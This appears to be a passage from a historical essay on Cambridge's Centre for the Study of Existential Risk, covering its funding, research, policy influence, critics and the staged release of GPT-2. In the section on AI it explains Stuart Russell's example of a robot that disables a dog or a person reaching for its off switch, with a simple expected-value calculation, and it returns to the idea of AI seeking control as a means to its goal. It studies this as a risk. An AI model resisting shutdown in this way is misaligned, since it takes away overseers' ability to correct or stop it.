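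In the same round, CSER advertised for an academic project manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the lack of one the centre's biggest bottleneck. Catherine Rhodes took up the post in January 2016. By March 2018, with six months of the Templeton project left, CSER had found some of the money it needed to continue. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries.

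### From AI to a class of risks

In CSER's job notices, AI no longer had the leading role it had in the founders' essays. CSER now put a general method for managing extreme risks first and the study of particular risks second. AI was one of six likely subjects, along with synthetic biology, geoengineering, virus research, systemic risks and biodiversity loss. The change was partly one of presentation, since the founders' list had been broad from the beginning.

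CSER said it started with methods because later projects on specific technologies could use them. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of the grant includes another reason, which is that new technologies will keep producing such risks for the foreseeable future, so people need to learn how to manage the whole class and not only the examples they can think of today.

The term for what the programme would study also changed, from "existential risk" in the 2013 bid to "extreme technological risk" in the 2015 project. CSER defined the new term as "high-impact risks associated with technological developments". CSER (2014) had used both terms when it announced a workshop with the German government in September 2014. The terms overlap, but a virus that escaped from a laboratory and killed 50 million people would be an extreme technological risk and probably not an existential one.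 The new term also leaves out natural disasters, but the founders had always set those aside, so its main effect was to let researchers study catastrophes that humanity would survive.

The founders' reasons for the new term are less clear than their reasons for the new method. The closest to an explanation is Price's later remark that a sharp line between existential and merely catastrophic risks would cut across researchers' interests, but he was talking about how people should work, not what to call the project. CSER may have wanted a less alarming name after two research councils had turned it down. The founders did worry about appearing flaky, and Ó hÉigeartaigh said that traditional funders found this kind of research hard to support. But any attempt to sound less alarming was limited, since the centre kept "existential" in its own name and the description of the Templeton grant ends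 with the hope of reducing the risk that humanity will be "wiped out by its own technological success".

The scope changed again. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a successor to what it calls the "pilot project". It drops the word "technological" and covers any risk whose effects cannot be contained within one region or industry.

### A separate home for AI

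The Templeton project still included AI through Liu's work, which the grant funded, as CRASSH's *Yang Liu* records. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in the interviews that CSER wanted a decision theorist because people tend to assume a machine will reason as they do, and may badly misjudge what it will do next. He said a mathematical account of how the machine chooses would let researchers prove things about its behaviour.

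Price gave an example he credited to the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A clever robot told to keep the kitchen floor clean would disable the family dog if the dog was about to pull out its power cord, because the robot cannot clean without power. Let *V* be the value the robot places on a clean floor and *q* the chance that something will cut its power before it finishes. If the robot does nothing, it can expect (1 − *q*) × *V*. If removing the threat reduces that value by *c*, it can expect *V* − *c*, which is more whenever *c* is less than *q* × *V*. The robot does not need to fear death to act this way, and the same calculation applies when the threat is a person reaching for the off switch.

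Liu was also supposed to connect academics with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, which had studied such problems largely outside universities. DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists the conferences that followed, beginning at Trinity College in July 2017 and continuing in Munich a year later.

The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, provided much more money for AI. In December 2015 it granted Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners in Oxford, London and Berkeley. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), staff at CSER and CRASSH had developed the proposal, but the new centre would be separate. It opened in October 2016 under Price, who remained academic director of CSER.

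Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, contrasted the new centre's remit with CSER's focus on catastrophic risk from AI and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The new centre would keep the long-term safety of AI at its core but also study nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons, and AI's possible benefits. He thought the ten years of funding mattered because talented people could now expect a lasting career in the subject. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, later counted ten projects at the centre, on subjects from aligning AI with human values to its effects on democracy and the stories people tell about AI.

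AI had become one item on CSER's list, but it now also had its own centre, which was funded for ten years, while Managing Extreme Technological Risk was funded for three. Liu also moved towards AI, and later held a research post at the Leverhulme Centre and in the Faculty of Philosophy.

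## What the research produced and whom it influenced

By the time the Templeton project ended in September 2018, people working at or with CSER had scanned biology for new risks, developed a way to classify catastrophes, written about the misuse of AI and proposed ways to represent future generations in British politics. The proposals on future generations had the clearest result, since they led to a parliamentary group.

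### Finding and classifying risks

Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, looked for developments that might affect the whole world within about 20 years and that few people outside the field knew about. When experts simply talk such things over, they tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The researchers therefore borrowed from the Delphi technique, in which experts score ideas anonymously, discuss them and score them again:

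1. Each of 27 participants from Britain and the United States submitted two to five issues. The organisers asked for a middling level of detail, because "regulation of bioengineering" would be too broad and a single symposium too narrow.
2. The organisers merged duplicates and removed names, which left 70 issues. Each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its plausibility, novelty and likely impact, and noted whether they had heard of it before.
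3. The organisers put the scores on a common scale and ranked the issues. Participants could save an issue from elimination, and 34 went forward.
4. Two or three participants, usually not experts on the issue, looked into each one.
5. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the participants discussed all 34 and scored them again in private. The top 20 made the final list, after two small adjustments.

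The common scale stops generous markers from counting for more than strict ones. If a participant's scores have an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, a score of *x* becomes

*z* = (*x* − *m*) ÷ *s*.

An 800 from someone whose scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 100 becomes 1, and so does a 350 for the same issue from a stricter colleague whose scores average 300 with a standard deviation of 50.

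The final list included yeast that makes opiates from sugar, attacks on the software that laboratories use to read and write DNA, and gene drives, which can push a trait through an entire wild species. It also identified a shortcoming in the official lists of dangerous organisms, which name species and strains rather than the abilities that make an organism dangerous. A virus assembled from several strains may therefore match none of the names.

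The participants agreed less than the paper suggests. Wintle and colleagues called the agreement in the first round "substantial", but it measured only 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was statistically significant, but this means only that the agreement was unlikely to be due to chance. The participants scored again in response to new evidence and discussion, so the final list may rest on firmer agreement than the first scores.

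The list also does not rank dangers. The group left out extreme risks from a few malicious people with better access to the technology, the danger Rees feared most, because bioengineers already discussed them widely. Timing was also hard to judge. The group expected vaccine platforms that can be quickly adapted to a new disease to matter most after more than ten years, but doctors were giving Covid-19 vaccines made on such platforms by the end of 2020.

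CSER researchers presented the scan in 2017 to the countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, but this is not evidence that any government changed its plans. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* repeated the method. Some of the original team recruited 38 participants from 13 countries for it, which addressed one of the first scan's acknowledged weaknesses.

Wintle also worked with Shahar Avin on a way to sort the catastrophes that people already knew about. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, divided each one into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. A pandemic that begins with an accident in a laboratory would look like this:

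- **Critical system:** The virus attacks people's bodies. If it also disrupts healthcare, food or power supplies, that disruption could do more harm than the disease.
- **Global spread:** The virus copies itself, travels through air or water, and reaches other continents through airports.
- **Failed prevention:** A technician may lack skill or misjudge the danger, the laboratory may be short of staff or reward the wrong behaviour, and no international body may be checking.

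A pandemic that starts because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases has much the same first two parts but differs in the third, so it needs a different remedy. The scheme also shows where one remedy would address several risks. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help in each case.

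This does not show that such food is the best use of money. The scheme leaves out probability, cost and effectiveness, which Avin and colleagues acknowledged funders would still need to consider. The paper's known influence is mostly within CSER. SJ Beard and Tom Hobson of CSER reprinted it in a 2024 anthology and described it as a framework for much of the centre's research. The paper also shows how far the subject had widened, since Rees co-wrote it and it included the natural disasters that he and the other founders had first set aside.

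### A group in Parliament

Future people cannot vote, and politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) compared six official bodies meant to correct this. When the paper first appeared in 2018, Natalie Jones was a doctoral student at Cambridge and a research affiliate of CSER.

| Country | Years | Main powers |
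|---|---|---|
| Finland | From 1993 | Research, advice, education |
| Israel | 2001 to 2006 | Advice, proposing and vetoing laws |
| Scotland | From 2005 | Research, advice, education |
| Hungary | 2008 to 2012 | Investigating complaints, legal enforcement |
| Singapore | From 2009 | Research, advice, education |
| Wales | From 2016 | Advice, binding recommendations |

The bodies in Israel and Hungary had some of the strongest powers, and neither lasted more than five years. Hungary's commissioner brought more than 200 substantial cases a year until a new government merged the office with others and cut its budget. Finland's parliamentary committee has no formal power over legislation, but the government has tended to adopt its responses to official reports on the future. Jones and colleagues thought the committee had enough power to be useful, but not so much that it made enemies. Six cases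 are too few to establish that stronger bodies are shorter-lived, and the Welsh body was too new to test this.

For Britain, the paper recommended, among other things, an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), which is an informal group of members of both houses that has no official powers. Cambridge students and members of Parliament launched one in 2017, and CSER hosted its secretariat. There is good evidence that the paper led to the group. The University of Cambridge quotes a member of the secretariat who said the group would not exist without CSER's research. That person was hardly independent, but the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) also traced the group "in large part" to the paper.

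The achievements of the APPG for Future Generations are harder to judge. It held five events on technological risk, began an inquiry into long-term thinking in government, and advised civil servants. Its co-chair, Lord Bird, said he would not have started his campaign for a Future Generations Bill without CSER's work, though the University of Cambridge could report only a draft bill. The group was cheap to run, spending £63,500 in the 13 months to June 2021, enough for about 1.7 full-time staff. Sam ran the secretariat from 2019 to 2021, then worked on it one day a week until 2023. In March 2023 the APPG published a report with a group in the Ukrainian parliament.

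### Malicious AI and the delay of GPT-2

CSER's most prominent work on AI began with a workshop that it organised with FHI in Oxford in February 2017. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), had 26 authors, including seven from FHI, four from CSER and three from the AI company OpenAI. It covered only deliberate harm using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so it left out the founders' main fear, a machine that harms people although nobody wants it to.

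The report divides attacks into digital, physical and political ones, and explains how AI could make old attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, or make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Email fraudsters, for example, have to choose between studying each victim to write a convincing message, which limits how many people they reach, and sending the same message to millions, which fools few of them. AI could remove that choice by studying the victims and writing the messages.

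Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. They urged policymakers to work with technical researchers, and AI researchers to take misuse into account and learn from computer security. They also proposed exploring risk assessments before publication in areas where results could be dangerous.

The University of Cambridge based its boldest claim about AI on this proposal, in a case study submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. This national assessment helps decide how much public money each British university receives, and universities write the case studies to win credit. According to this one, OpenAI delayed publishing some results in early 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation".

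The results concerned GPT-2, a program that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of a text and that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model in February 2019 but kept back the full one. It wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and phishing. It also quoted its Charter, in which it had said that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. The 2019 statement mentions neither CSER nor the 2018 report.

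But OpenAI had little need to credit advice that its own staff had helped to write. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage all worked on both the report and the GPT-2 statement. Brundage, the report's lead author, had since joined OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) had described nearly a year of work with FHI, CSER and others, and had listed risk assessment before publication as a possible solution. It is unknown whether the three learned the idea from CSER or brought it to the report themselves. The case study's evidence is a testimonial from someone at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations, not from OpenAI. It is fair to say that CSER helped to develop an idea that OpenAI then tried, but calling it "the CSER recommendation" gives one of several partners too much credit.

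The case study also claims that the delay changed how other AI researchers behaved, and here OpenAI's evidence supports it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released four increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months, watching for misuse before each step. The paper reports that people discussed misuse but finds little sign that anyone attempted it. The developers of GROVER, a similar model, also released theirs in stages, and a student who had copied GPT-2 decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. Another pair published their copy, partly to show how easy copying was. The paper thanks CSER's Haydn Belfield for comments and cites work on release practices by Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre, so Cambridge researchers were at least part of the discussion.

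Some people questioned the delay. A day after OpenAI's announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) quoted the 2018 report's advice to consult a wider range of experts, agreed with it, and made a case for releasing the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, one of whose staff had co-written the 2018 report, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better and objected to hints of danger without evidence.

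### Cambridge's other claims

The case study's other evidence is uneven. The University of Cambridge says that CSER influenced the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works to reduce existential risk. It relies on a testimonial from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who was well placed to know but was also one of CSER's first advisers. Tallinn co-founded both organisations, which makes it very likely that CSER influenced the institute but hard to separate that influence from his own.

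The university claims that CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI. Its evidence is a copy of the advice that CSER submitted. To show influence, the university would also need to identify a passage that the Commission changed because of the advice, or an official who remembered being persuaded by it.

Another claim is that CSER influenced Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. In May 2014 Partha Dasgupta helped to run a Vatican workshop on sustainability, and afterwards he urged the Pope to speak about climate change. A report from the workshop partly informed the encyclical. Dasgupta may well have made a difference, but CSER had barely any staff or money at the time, so it is difficult to see what its research contributed.

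To show who read the Malicious Use report, the university points to footnotes in two other reports, one by a House of Lords committee and one by a partnership led by two American government agencies. The Malicious Use report also prompted workshops on propaganda and false information with the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's defence laboratory.

### Building a field

CSER also tried to create a community of researchers. By the time of the case study, it had held two international conferences and more than 35 workshops and hosted over 60 visitors. These figures don't measure how the events and visits changed what people did afterwards. CSER also advised new centres on what to study, and in 2019 the Global Challenges Foundation commissioned it to write two reports on how the world governs catastrophic risks.

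Price's hiring plan had helped to scatter research on existential risk across many journals. To bring it together, CSER's researchers built a bibliography called TERRA. People judge whether publications are relevant, and a machine-learning program helps to find more. The bibliography allows newcomers to see what others have done, although it does not give researchers a shared method.

In a 2018 paper, Adrian Currie argued that research on existential risk needs a particular kind of creativity that most sciences do not reward. In Currie's terms, a "well-adapted" science has incentives that suit its problem. Young scientists usually do best by making small advances that colleagues can recognise, but someone studying an unprecedented catastrophe may need to try an approach with no established audience.

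CSER's practice supports the diagnosis. Price expected the postdocs to publish in their home disciplines, where the old incentives apply. Participants in the biology scan likewise rejected some issues as too improbable or too far off, though Wintle and colleagues admitted that such issues can be good ones for a horizon scan. But rewarding unusual ideas also rewards bad ones, and research on existential risk has few experiments that would expose them.

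### The critics

The most thorough criticism came from inside the field, in *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER. They objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they associated above all with Nick Bostrom. It combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and the belief that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. Under this approach, a million years of peaceful human life without advanced technology might count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp thought a small and unrepresentative group should not make that judgement for everyone. They also doubted that anyone can calculate expected value when the probabilities are unknown.

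The founders' case depends less than Bostrom's on this kind of future. They worried about technology that might kill everyone, which is bad on almost any view of a good future. But Price used Parfit's point about future generations, and the founders' argument for research depends on guessed probabilities. The complaint about representation also applies to CSER. Wintle and colleagues described their method as democratic, yet the voters were 27 specialists from two rich countries, and the organisers deliberately excluded policymakers. Extinction affects everybody, so there is a good case for asking more people which risks they would accept, though a public vote would not show how likely a virus is to escape.

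CSER did not disown the criticism. Beard and Hobson put it second in their 2024 anthology, ahead of the paper by Avin and colleagues.

A related worry is that someone with a financial interest in AI helped pay for research on its dangers. Tallinn, CSER's first donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which develops advanced AI. CSER did not depend on him alone, because it later received money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Isaac Newton Trust, which are not technology companies. Still, researchers have a reason to avoid offending any funder when few support their subject and most posts last only a few years.

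In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, took a much harsher view of the whole field, calling speculation about superintelligent AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". Grba argues that it borrows from science fiction and religion, distracts people from harm that AI already causes, and helps large companies present themselves as the only ones fit to build dangerous machines. The examples come mainly from Bostrom and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. One is Bostrom's discussion of a world in which everyone wears a device that lets the authorities watch them constantly. Grba thinks such a proposal could itself help cause a catastrophe.

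This last point is serious because it describes how research on risk could backfire. The argument about companies is a weaker objection to the research, since a company may exploit a danger that is real. Grba also sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But the usual argument does not require that, since an AI could seek control as a means to its goal, like Russell's cleaning robot. Finally, Grba objects that nobody can predict superintelligence without a precise definition of intelligence. Brundage and colleagues avoided this problem by writing about criminals, drones and propaganda over the next five years.

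### CSER after FHI

FHI, CSER's older partner, closed in April 2024. Its staff blamed a long administrative dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which they said had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money since 2020. Oxford never gave a detailed explanation, so the cause remains uncertain. If the staff's dates are right, the dispute began before the two scandals that Grba recounts became public: a racist email that Bostrom, FHI's director, had written in 1996 and apologised for in 2023, and the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism. The scandals could still have made Oxford less willing to settle the dispute.

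Cambridge instead combined CSER and the Leverhulme Centre in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023. CSER has continued to publish, and its recent work covers much more than AI. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues study how dangers can arise from the connections between the world's systems, as well as from a single hazard such as a virus. Nine of the 12 authors, including Kemp, listed CSER as their affiliation. Ó hÉigeartaigh listed the Leverhulme Centre, and Anders Sandberg, formerly of FHI, listed an institute in Stockholm.
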